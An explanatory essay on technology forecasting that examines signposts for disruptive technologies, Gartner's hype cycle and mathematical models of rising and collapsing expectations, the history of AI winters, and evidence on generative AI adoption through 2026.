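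The researchers also found no reliable evidence that an advance becomes more likely the longer a capability has gone without one. A first test suggested that it might become less likely, but the pattern disappeared when they allowed for slow changes in the general rate of progress.

This evidence comes from only one industry, electronic components, and catalogues list what companies sell, not what laboratories have achieved. M'Hamdi and Jeong also had to withdraw two capabilities because the catalogue records mixed incompatible measurements, such as the current a transistor can carry and the current it leaks. These results don't show that market conditions never help to predict technology. But the forecasts were for modest gains in familiar products with twenty years of data, which should be easier to predict than a black swan.

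M'Hamdi and Jeong propose using language models to collect the missing facts from old documents. They warn that in any test of this kind, a model trained on recent text may already contain information about which technologies succeeded, and that telling it to ignore everything after 2010 does not remove that information.

### Signposts

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposed that people and computers share the work of forecasting. A committee wrote it for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which wanted warning of technologies that might emerge in the next 10 to 20 years. The committee thought the main faults of existing forecasts were that they went out of date soon after publication and relied heavily on Western, English-speaking experts, most of them over 40. It recommended a permanent system that would continuously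 take in new evidence and draw on younger people, other languages and the general public as well as experts.

The committee distinguished four things that forecasters often run together:

- A vision is a loosely described future, such as the end of the petrol engine in passenger cars.
- A measurement of interest is a quantity to follow, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram.
- A signpost is a recognisable future event that would call for action, such as the sale of a battery that beats petrol on energy per kilogram, energy per litre and price per unit of energy.
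- A signal is a piece of evidence that has already appeared, such as a large order by Apple for a new type of touch screen.

A signpost turns a vague expectation into one that people can check. Szilard's patent contained a very good one, an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. For the intercontinental missile, the measurement to watch would have been the range of the best rocket. The committee also recommended watching for new tools, because they often appear before the technologies that depend on them.

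But a forecaster can choose the wrong signpost. Batteries still store far less energy per kilogram than petrol, yet by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Electric motors waste much less energy than petrol engines, and drivers needed only enough range for their journeys. A car maker that waited for the committee's signpost would have missed the change.

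The National Research Council committee's checklist for identifying disruptive technologies has a different weakness. Its ten questions include whether a technology greatly increases its value to users and whether it becomes mainstream. Nobody can answer these with confidence until the technology has succeeded, so they are better suited to recognizing a disruptive technology afterward than to detecting one early.

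A system that collects everything would also produce a huge number of false alarms. The National Research Council calculates that looking for connections between every pair in a set of a million items could take about a trillion computations. If only one comparison in a billion produced a meaningless coincidence, analysts would still have a thousand to investigate. The committee wanted people to decide which data mattered before collecting them, and it wanted the system to include past technologies that failed as well as ones that succeeded.

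Evidence that the approach works is harder to find than descriptions of it. The committee planned a workshop at which specialists would design such a system, and a second volume, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), appeared the same year. American intelligence agencies later funded FUSE, a research programme with a similar aim, which scanned papers and patents for signs of emerging fields. The programme's existence does not show how accurate it was.

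The committee also made its proposal hard to test by arguing that people should judge a forecast by "the value of its insights" and not by how many predictions come true. This is partly reasonable, because a warning may lead people to prevent the event it describes. But almost any forecast can seem insightful to the person who paid for it. A fair test would need a dated list of signposts, written in advance, that included those nobody reached and those that, like the battery, proved unnecessary.

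## How expectations for a technology rise and collapse

Patents and product catalogues show what inventors have already done, but investors, journalists and governments act largely on what they expect inventors to do next. These expectations can rise and fall much faster than the technology changes. People may dismiss a technology a few years after expecting it to change the world, even if its engineers have made steady progress throughout.

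The hype cycle is the best-known description of this pattern. Jackie Fenn drew it in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner, an American company that advises businesses on technology. The names of its stages draw partly on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's allegory of a traveller who must cross the Slough of Despond to reach the Celestial City.

### Gartner's five stages

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes the stages in this order:

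1. Innovation trigger: a technical breakthrough, product launch or similar event gets people talking.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it can do what they need.
3. Trough of disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. Slope of enlightenment: early users see some benefits, and others begin to understand how to adapt the product to their own organisations.
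5. Plateau of productivity: more users see real benefits, and the product becomes mainstream.

The height of the curve represents expectations, not capability or adoption. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) place most of the rise and fall before the S-shaped curve of adoption begins. Few people have used the technology at that stage, so most have to judge it by what others say.

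Gartner says that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, but that some never complete it. Because some technologies do not recover, being in the trough is not enough to make a technology a good investment. An investor also needs evidence about the particular technology, which the curve does not supply.

### Two curves added together

Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino explain the shape as the sum of two curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, attribute to excitement, social contagion and quick judgements. The other is an S-curve, which represents how mature the technology is. A simple version of the sum is:

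height in year t = h × e^(−(t − a)² ÷ 2s²) + m ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − b)))

The bell peaks at height h in year a and has a standard deviation of s years. The S-curve levels off at m, has steepness r and reaches half its final height in year b.

Suppose the bell peaks at 1 in year 3, with a standard deviation of one year, and the S-curve levels off at 0.8, with a steepness of 1. If the S-curve's midpoint is in year 9, the total is lowest in year 6. In that year the bell contributes e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and the S-curve contributes 0.8 ÷ (1 + e³), or 0.038, for a total of about 0.05. If the midpoint is in year 4, the S-curve is already high when the bell collapses, and the total never falls below about 0.7 after the peak.

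| Midpoint of the S-curve | Peak | Low point of the trough | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Year 6 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Year 9 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The initial excitement and the final value of the technology are the same in every row. Only the delay between the promise and a working product differs, and that difference alone turns a mild disappointment into an almost total loss of interest. A deep trough is therefore poor evidence that a technology is bad. It is also poor evidence that a recovery is coming, because if the product were never going to work, the total in year 6 would be 0.01 instead of 0.05, and few observers could tell the difference.

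The formula's obvious weakness is that it adds expectations to maturity, although they have no common unit. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, replace them with quantities that can be counted. Their bell curve is the number of scientific papers published on a subject each year. Their S-curve is the number of patents filed each year, which they assume is proportional to the total number of papers published so far, after a delay. On this assumption, engineers can keep inventing at a high rate after scientists have moved on, because they draw on the accumulated knowledge.

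In this version, the trough disappears if the delay is short compared with the time papers take to reach their peak. Campani and Vaglio found no trough for organic light-emitting diodes, now common in phone screens, whose patents took off about five years after the research did. To combine papers with patents, they set the highest number of patents at half the height of the highest number of papers, and a different scale would have changed the depth of any trough. Their model includes no disillusionment, yet a gap between the end of a burst of research and the start of a burst of patents is enough to produce the famous shape. The shape alone therefore doesn't show that anyone was disappointed.

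### How analysts place technologies on the curve

Gartner publishes around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019). Gartner uses no formula to place each technology on the cycle, and its analysts have described the process in interviews.

Each technology is a dot on the curve, and one analyst is responsible for it. Three or four authors are named on each chart, but they collect the dots from dozens of colleagues, and one analyst said that as many as 400 people could be involved. The analysts consult market forecasts, talk to vendors and clients, read press coverage and sometimes look at Google Trends. One of them called the dot's final position a "judgment call".

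The analysts then argue about it in meetings, where colleagues demand evidence that a technology has advanced. These arguments partly protect against the analysts' own enthusiasm. Many of them used to work in the fields they cover, and an experienced analyst said that newer colleagues tend to move their dots forward every year, sometimes without evidence that more people are using the technology.

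But the analysts argue only about how far along the curve a technology has travelled. They use the same curve for every technology, so one that became steadily more popular without ever disappointing anyone would have no place on the chart. One analyst also said that Gartner never moves a dot backwards, since this would mean admitting a mistake, and that it might let the market catch up instead. Gartner has broken this rule at least once, with edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in distant data centres. It moved edge AI forward in 2023 and back in 2024. Technologies therefore appear to advance in an orderly way from year to year partly because of the rules for drawing the chart.

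An analyst said that a technology can now stay on Gartner's chart for at most three years, to make room for new ones. Gartner thinks the whole cycle often takes three to five years, so a technology may be removed before readers learn how it turned out. Other technologies never appear on the chart. Gartner's analysts dismissed the smartphone, and they now use it as a cautionary example when training new colleagues.

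The chart can also influence the technologies on it. According to the analysts, some vendors have changed their plans to fit the chart, and large American banks have used it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. One analyst recalled clients complaining that they had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance and then could not deploy it.

The chart is better described as opinion than as an "objective map", as Gartner calls it. In a legal notice on the same page, Gartner says that its publications consist of opinions, which readers should not take as statements of fact.

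### How promises become obligations

A bell-shaped curve describes the rise and fall of expectations but doesn't explain it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations look for an explanation in how people win support for new technologies. In an influential 2006 article, Mads Borup and three colleagues described expectations as representations of future technological situations and capabilities. These representations may be wrong, but people act on them because they have little other information. Shi and Herniman cite Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs, who suggest that expected performance influences early decisions more than current performance does, because there are few ways to measure a technology in its first years.

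Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, has described how a promise turns into a requirement. Suppose researchers tell a ministry that a new battery could double the range of electric cars within five years. The ministry funds them, and other laboratories and car makers join in to avoid being left behind. The ministry has to account for its spending, so it makes the doubled range a target. The researchers must now achieve what they had offered only as a possibility. If they raise the range by 30 per cent, they will have failed, although the same result might have earned praise if they had promised nothing.

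When researchers miss a target they promised to meet, their next promise is less credible. The failure may also hurt people who never made the promise, because a minister may not be able to tell a cautious battery researcher from a reckless one. But cautious researchers have trouble raising money when their rivals promise more. Exaggeration can therefore make sense for each laboratory even if it eventually harms all of them.

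Shared expectations also help explain why so many organisations join at once. According to Shi and Herniman's summary of work by Kornelia Konrad, another of Borup's co-authors, people come to take a collective expectation for granted, and companies feel that ignoring it will hurt their image. The expectation also gives scientists, firms and officials a common point of reference. Konrad lists things that can reverse such an expectation, including disappointing results from prominent projects, new hopes for a competing technology and trouble in financial markets.

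This account is better at explaining a collapse than at predicting when one will come, because a missed promise damages credibility only if funders decide that it matters. Supporters of nuclear fusion have missed their predicted dates for decades, yet governments still fund it and private investors have recently put in billions of dollars.

### A model of collective disillusionment

A sudden collapse does not require a sudden piece of bad news. Hashemi and colleagues demonstrate this with a mathematical model in which people form their opinions from a shared pool of information. It has four rules:

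- New pieces of information arrive in the pool at a rate of λ a month, and all of them are enthusiastic at first.
- Experts read μ pieces a month, always taking the oldest, and μ is greater than λ.
- If a piece has waited less than T months, it is still enthusiastic, and the expert puts a fresh one in its place.
- If it has waited longer than T months, the technology's faults have had time to come to light. The piece has turned sceptical, and the expert discards it.

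The number of pieces in the pool represents collective enthusiasm. Suppose that 10 pieces arrive each month, the experts read 40 a month, and pieces turn sceptical after six months. At first the experts read every piece before it turns sceptical and put it back, so the pool grows by 10 a month. After 24 months it holds 240 pieces, which take six months to read. Pieces that arrive after that will turn sceptical before anyone reads them, but the experts are still reading older ones, so enthusiasm keeps growing. In month 30 the pool reaches 300. The experts then reach the sceptical pieces and discard 40 a month while only 10 arrive, and by month 38 the pool is down to 60.

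- Size of the fall = μ × T
- Length of the fall = μ × T ÷ (μ − λ)

Enthusiasm took 30 months to build up and eight to collapse, although nothing happened in month 30 except that people found out what had been true for some time. The fall is steeper than the rise whenever the experts read more than twice as fast as new information arrives. (For a full cycle from one trough to the next, Hashemi and colleagues print a formula that gives 18.5 months in this example. Their rules give 32, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

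The model contains no measure of how well the technology works, apart from the time its faults take to emerge, so it has no plateau of productivity and would repeat the same rise and fall forever. Hashemi and colleagues do not fit it to the history of a real technology. They show that a delay in learning about faults can be enough to cause a crash, but not that such delays usually cause one.

They also ask how quickly an investor can detect that the fall has begun. An investor who reacts to every dip will sell too early, but waiting for certainty means selling too late. In their calculation, the average delay in detecting the fall grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so an investor can make false alarms much rarer while adding only a modest delay. This assumes that the investor knows how fast enthusiasm normally grows and how much it fluctuates.

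### The funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Artificial intelligence has the best-known history of such collapses. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations. He expected that within a decade researchers would duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information.

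The first big funding cut was in machine translation, which the American military had supported generously. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding dried up.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1973. He concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised", and British support collapsed. That year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had been by far the largest funder of AI, and had given its favoured laboratories money without competitive review or firm commitments to deliver anything. Holloway's *The First AI Winter* also mentions that grants worth $3 million a year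 were cancelled. Other histories usually identify these as ARPA's grants for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University.

Missed promises made AI easier to cut, but the people who cut it also had other reasons, which writers often leave out. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the research council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Congress acted because, during the Vietnam War, its members had come to worry that the military had too much power over university research.

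### The boom and bust of expert systems

Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, their leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. Some commercial evidence supported this claim. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, which began with 480 rules, to turn customers' requirements into detailed plans for building their computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

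Feigenbaum also warned that Japan would overtake American computing unless the government spent heavily on AI. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative. It promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, the plan assumed that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware.

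In 1984, while money was still pouring into AI, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues discussed the danger of excessive expectations at a conference (*The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, autonomous vehicles had failed, Japan had given up, every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, but he did not think it very likely.

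Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could deliver in ten years, and he admitted that he had not. He expected the damage to spread through large companies, which were setting up AI groups with barely trained staff. He thought the companies' presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials when these groups disappointed them. He considered the press irrelevant, whereas Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes a chain reaction in which pessimism passes from researchers to the press. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, by contrast, thought government funding would probably continue.

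DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Its work on speech recognition had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the agency faced budget cuts. Meanwhile, companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain expert systems, the software meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, a team few other companies could afford.

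Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, and start-ups with close links to universities sold both. But ordinary companies could use relational databases, which became standard business software. The two technologies differed more in the product than in the hype. In the two-curve model, the S-curve for expert systems levelled off too low to make up for the fading excitement.

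### Several causes at once

In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, the computer scientist Hendler (2008) attributes the winter of the 1980s to three conditions that coincided, according to Wilson's (2025) summary in *NLP Meets the World*. The American government had cut its funding for AI research in the 1970s, but the effect took five to ten years to appear because projects already approved ran their course. AI researchers had also "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, in favour of subjects where they had made less progress. And AI hardware had become dramatically cheaper, which disrupted the established order in research.

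The delay in this explanation does not fit the dates perfectly. If the main cuts came in about 1973, their effects should have appeared between 1978 and 1983, when AI was heading into a boom. The effects may have been a shortage of people and ideas rather than money. Schank said in 1984 that an ARPA official had complained to him of having more money for scientific research than there were researchers to spend it on. A field short of people and ideas could attract investors for several years before its lack of new results became obvious.

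Cheaper hardware also directly hurt the AI business. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, but ordinary workstations soon became good enough to replace them.

Wilson cautions that judging whether such conditions exist at a given time is partly subjective. Hendler was also explaining a single event in hindsight, so we can't tell how often the same three conditions have coincided without a winter following.

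### Whether research shrank too

Historians disagree about whether AI research declined as much as funding and publicity, which are easier to trace. Haigh accepts that there was a real AI winter in the late 1980s, but denies that there was one in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. These were supposedly the worst years of the first winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978.

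These figures show that interest in AI was spreading, but joining a society costs little, and membership doesn't show who had money for research. Haigh concedes that the few famous laboratories that depended on ARPA may have suffered. Their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches, so people may have taken their experience for the whole field's. Hendler's delay could also reconcile the accounts. If cuts take five to ten years to have their effect, a field could lose much of its funding in 1973 and still be growing in 1978.

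Even the second AI winter was milder in universities than in the press. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the 1980s peak. Yet in 1991 the main American computing societies made AI one of ten subjects every computer science student should study. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

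Pitkäranta and Hyvönen compared 16 published illustrations of AI's history and found that they typically show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None includes the Semantic Web, an attempt to make web pages intelligible to software that could reason about them, although research on it boomed between 2000 and 2010. Its researchers used methods from traditional AI, but the standard classification of computer science files their work under information systems. Researchers working on neural networks, the basis of most AI today, also continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In 1984, McDermott's worst case for AI had included everybody hurriedly renaming their projects. A count of work labelled "artificial intelligence" will exaggerate any fall in research, because researchers have good reason to drop the label when it stops attracting money.

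## Whether hype cycles can be predicted

Almost anyone can draw a technology's history as a hype cycle once it is over, but predicting one is harder. While the technology is still rising, a forecaster has to state how to measure expectations, when that measure will start to fall, and how likely the technology is to recover.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that newspapers will publish half as many articles about home robots within two years, and that there is then a 40 per cent chance that a fifth of households will own one within ten years. Other people can check both predictions, and after enough such forecasts they can work out how well calibrated the forecaster is.

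Gartner's chart offers much less. It gives no date for the turn, only a broad range of years until a technology matures, and no probability of recovery. Its vertical axis has no units, and its meaning has changed. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a Gartner guide for clients, labelled the axis "visibility", but the company now says that it measures expectations.

### Following technologies from chart to chart

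Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening of an article by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, who says a quick search for reviews of the old charts turned up nothing useful. He then tracked each technology through Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. If the curve were accurate, a technology near the peak in one chart should be in the trough a few years later and climbing out a few years after that.

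Few technologies have followed Gartner's hype cycle. Mullany came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, over 50 of them in only one year. He found just a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had identified early and that then moved along the curve roughly as expected. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

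The Economist extended Mullany's data in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from first excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never come out.

If 20 technologies in every 100 complete the sequence, and they are the four in ten that recover from the trough, then 50 must have entered it. The other 50 either succeeded without a trough or faded before reaching one. This holds only if The Economist counted both figures from the same set of technologies. "Perhaps a fifth" is also approximate. If the true share were 15 or 25 per cent, about 38 or 63 technologies would have entered the trough.

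Forecasting from the base rate, a 40 per cent chance of recovery, is much more accurate than following the hype curve, which shows every technology recovering. On the Brier score, where lower is better, giving every technology in the trough a 40 per cent chance scores 0.24, while being certain that each will recover scores 0.60. But always saying 50 per cent, which requires no knowledge, scores 0.25, so the base rate alone is barely better than knowing nothing. An analyst would be worth paying only if they could tell which technologies will recover.

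The base rate also has weaknesses. It is based on the positions of Gartner's dots, which are analysts' opinions, so a "recovery" means that an analyst moved a dot. Gartner (2024) chose the 25 technologies on that year's chart from more than 2,000, looking for those that could bring transformational benefits within two to ten years, so the rate for ordinary technologies may be quite different. Some technologies also disappear from later editions of the chart, so some that The Economist counted as lost may have recovered afterward.

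### Tidal power, gasification and solar panels

Before Mullany compared Gartner's charts with one another, researchers at Stanford had tried comparing them with outside evidence. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) collected the company's charts for the energy and utility industries from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested three more closely: tidal power, photovoltaic panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles as a measure of visibility and search requests as a measure of interest, then compared the results with Gartner's placements.

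They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the method. They mainly recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model connecting measurable quantities to a position on the curve. Without one, two analysts looking at the same evidence can place a technology in different stages, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Steinert returned to the question in *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016). The two researchers searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of the cycle and found what they call incongruences. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but suggested looking for them within the older models of a technology's life cycle, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

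Steinert and Leifer's three technologies are too few to give a failure rate. Power stations are also an unusual test because they take years to build and depend heavily on subsidies, so their ups and downs may have little in common with those of software. When the news count disagrees with Gartner's placement of a technology on its curve, the analyst may have misjudged the technology, or the news count may be a poor measure of expectations. Even a larger sample would not show which is true without an agreed measure of expectations.

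Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, systematically reviewed the literature and found that academics and industry see the hype cycle differently. They found some benefits, but they also list flaws in its method and in how Gartner gathers information, and they think it oversimplifies complex events. They recommend, among other things, a mathematical version of the model backed by evidence, much as Steinert and Leifer had fifteen years earlier.

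### Why the curve seems to fit

Many people recognise the curve even though few technologies follow it. Mullany blames memory, in a passage quoted by David Gerard, a systems administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency. Mullany argues that people remember their past predictions as better than they were, and that they remember successful technologies more easily because they are surrounded by them.

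The Economist's figures show how strong the second effect could be. Of 50 technologies that enter the trough, 20 recover and 30 don't. Years later, people who try to recall technologies that once disappointed will mostly think of ones they now use, so nearly every trough they remember will have ended in a recovery, although only 40 per cent did.

The curve itself has the same bias, because left of the trough it describes every technology that attracts attention, but right of the trough it describes only those that survived. Gerard traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. Fosdick did not assume that it would become useful. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies had a future, whereas the later curve leaves out the technologies that had none.

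Technology names make it hard to correct these biases by going back to the charts. The smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, so it seemed to have skipped the peak and the trough. Linden and Fenn describe how machine learning and a branch of statistics merged in the 1990s to become "data mining", and how grid computing split in two. A researcher who tracks technologies by name will count a merger as two failures and one new technology. A technology can also be in two stages at once. In 2003 Gartner's analysts thought speech recognition was recovering in call centres while it was still in the trough on desktop computers.

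Media attention is also a poor measure of expectations. Newspapers wrote a great deal about cryptocurrency in November 2022 because the exchange FTX had collapsed, not because expectations were high. Falling coverage is also ambiguous, since Linden and Fenn note that hype usually disappears when a technology is fully mature. Journalists may stop writing about a product because it failed or because everyone has one. Linden and Fenn also explain that Gartner places young technologies on the curve mainly by the amount of hype and older ones more by their maturity. The definition of the curve's height therefore changes partway along, so a forecaster cannot predict it.

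Finally, companies and investors act on Gartner's chart, so a published forecast can change what it describes. If Gartner announces that a technology is entering the trough, some buyers will wait and its makers will sell less, so the announcement will partly cause the trough. But other clients may take the trough as a signal to start looking at the technology, which would make the trough shallower. The two effects could cancel out. Measuring either would require something like withholding a random half of the placements and comparing the two groups, which Gartner has no commercial reason to do.

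### A category for every outcome

Gartner's analysts have long known that many technologies depart from the curve. Linden and Fenn say that a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through it, and they give names to the exceptions.

| Type | What happens | Examples from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Matures in two to four years, without the peak or the trough | Instant messaging, text messages |
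| Long-fuse | Takes one or two decades | E-mail, the internet |
| Phoenix | Goes through enthusiasm and disappointment again and again | Artificial intelligence, biometrics |
| Ghost | Basically works, but too few people want it | Interactive television, video on demand |
| Extinct | A competitor replaces it before it matures | Analogue high-definition television |

The table shows that Gartner's analysts had said by 2003 that a technology might fail before reaching the plateau. In one of his complaints, Gerard credits a later Gartner report, from 2018, with this admission. In Gartner's undated recording *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker also says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out.

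The hype cycle model now allows for so many paths that hardly any history could contradict it. It has a name for a technology that rises once or repeatedly, recovers in two years or twenty, or dies. These names would be useful in prediction only if analysts could assign them early. Linden and Fenn list some early signs. Fast-track technologies are valuable and simple to use, have several strong vendors, run on existing infrastructure and spread quickly from consumers to companies. Long-fuse technologies inspire a science-fiction kind of fascination, or need new infrastructure, scarce skills or big changes in how companies work.

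Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, has signs from both lists. People could use it in a web browser from the first day, and many began using it at work without being asked. But it had also inspired much science fiction, and companies may have to reorganise to get much out of it. An analyst who applied the lists in 2022 could have concluded only that it might take between two and twenty years.

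The examples in the table also show how hard it is to pick the right type. Video on demand was a "ghost" in 2003 because it had too little user interest or business justification. Netflix began streaming four years later, and watching programmes on demand is now ordinary. Linden and Fenn allowed that ghosts sometimes return, but the label didn't help investors predict whether video on demand would.

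Drawing on earlier comparisons, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a broad, vague promise survives disappointment better than a narrow one, because its supporters can change direction or rename it. Supporters of a drug that fails to treat its one disease don't have those options. The argument is plausible and might predict recovery better than a single base rate of 40 per cent, but it is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on a list of technologies drawn up in advance. Vagueness also makes recovery harder to establish, because supporters who can redefine the promise after each disappointment can nearly always claim that it has come true.

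### A warning for buyers

Gartner's best defence is that it meant the curve as a guide to when a company should adopt a technology, given its goals, and never as a law. The 2003 guide advises companies not to buy a technology just because everyone is talking about it, or ignore it just because it has disappointed people. Adventurous companies may buy before the trough if the technology is strategically important to them, while cautious ones can usually wait and learn from others' mistakes.

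This can be good advice even if only a fifth of technologies complete the cycle. The first half depends only on Fosdick's observation that publicity runs ahead of usefulness, and the second on some technologies recovering, for which 40 per cent is enough.

How much a buyer should risk in the trough depends on the probability that the technology will recover, which the curve doesn't show. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a disappointing technology that will pay back a fixed sum if it recovers and nothing otherwise. If recovery were certain, any return above $1 million would justify the spending. At a 40 per cent chance of recovery, the return has to exceed $2.5 million. A manager who follows the curve and overlooks the technologies that never recover will accept projects that lose money on average.

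Gartner's analysts also weaken this defence by not keeping to it. Linden and Fenn twice call the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable" in the same guide that lists the technologies that escape it. Vendors have used this claim. Gerard describes how promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain cite the curve as proof of a coming recovery whenever prices or projects collapse. He points out that this argument is weakest in the trough, when there is the least evidence that the product works. Linden and Fenn themselves recommend deciding what to buy with other tools, which rate opportunities against each other.

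### Generative AI after August 2024

Generative AI offers a test of the hype cycle with specific dates. Goldman (2024) recalls in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that the term had been on one of Gartner's charts since 2020. Most people first noticed the technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 21 August 2024, Gartner announced that generative AI was past the peak of inflated expectations, because businesses were turning from excitement about the models to uses that would earn a return.

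Many others had the same impression that summer. Goldman had written two weeks earlier that the coming adjustment would be painful but not a bad thing. *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (Hiltzik, 2024) described companies that had rushed into AI for fear of missing out and then struggled to find a use for it. The founder of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had just lost almost $10 billion on paper in a day. The Economist reported that the share of companies using AI to produce goods or services had slipped from 5.4 per cent early in the year to 4.8 per cent in the US Census Bureau's regular survey.

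People drew opposite conclusions from the same disappointment with AI. Hiltzik saw a deflating bubble. An article from the University of South Australia (2024) placed AI in its "period of disillusionment" but was optimistic, because companies were already adopting it more realistically, with smaller, cheaper models and software that supported workers instead of replacing them. The hype cycle could support either view, since its curve falls and then rises again. Neither writer gave a probability that use would recover.

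AI use recovered quickly. By early August 2025, 9.7 per cent of companies were telling the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025. That was double the figure that had worried The Economist a year earlier.

Later figures are not comparable with these, because towards the end of 2025 the Bureau widened its question to cover the use of AI in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and would answer yes to the new one. On the wider question, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). The difference between 4.8 per cent in 2024 and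 22 per cent in 2026 therefore reflects a change in wording as well as a change in behaviour. Both questions cover every kind of AI, not only generative AI.

With those limits, the survey gives a rough check on Gartner's stages. According to Linden and Fenn, fewer than 5 per cent of likely users have adopted a technology when it starts to climb out of the trough, and about 30 per cent when it reaches the plateau. By 2025 Gartner had lowered the plateau threshold to about 20 per cent, at least in the chart for the oil and gas industry that GE Vernova's *Navigating the Future* describes. If every American company counts as a likely user, AI was near the end of the trough in August 2024 and well up the slope a year later. In 2026 it had reached the newer threshold for the plateau but not the older one.

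Gartner's analysts were more pessimistic. The speaker in their recording says generative AI is only starting to enter the trough, and Gartner (2025) stressed that just 25 per cent of workers had used it to greatly reduce the effort of a critical task. If the technology did mature in four years, it would match the speed of fast-track technologies but not the lack of fanfare expected of them.

Revenue has grown even faster than use, though the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). No auditor had confirmed those figures. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Reuters's *Anthropic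 revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* reports, from a single unnamed source, that the figure for OpenAI's rival Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Even if these reports are a third too high, customers are paying many times what they paid in 2024.

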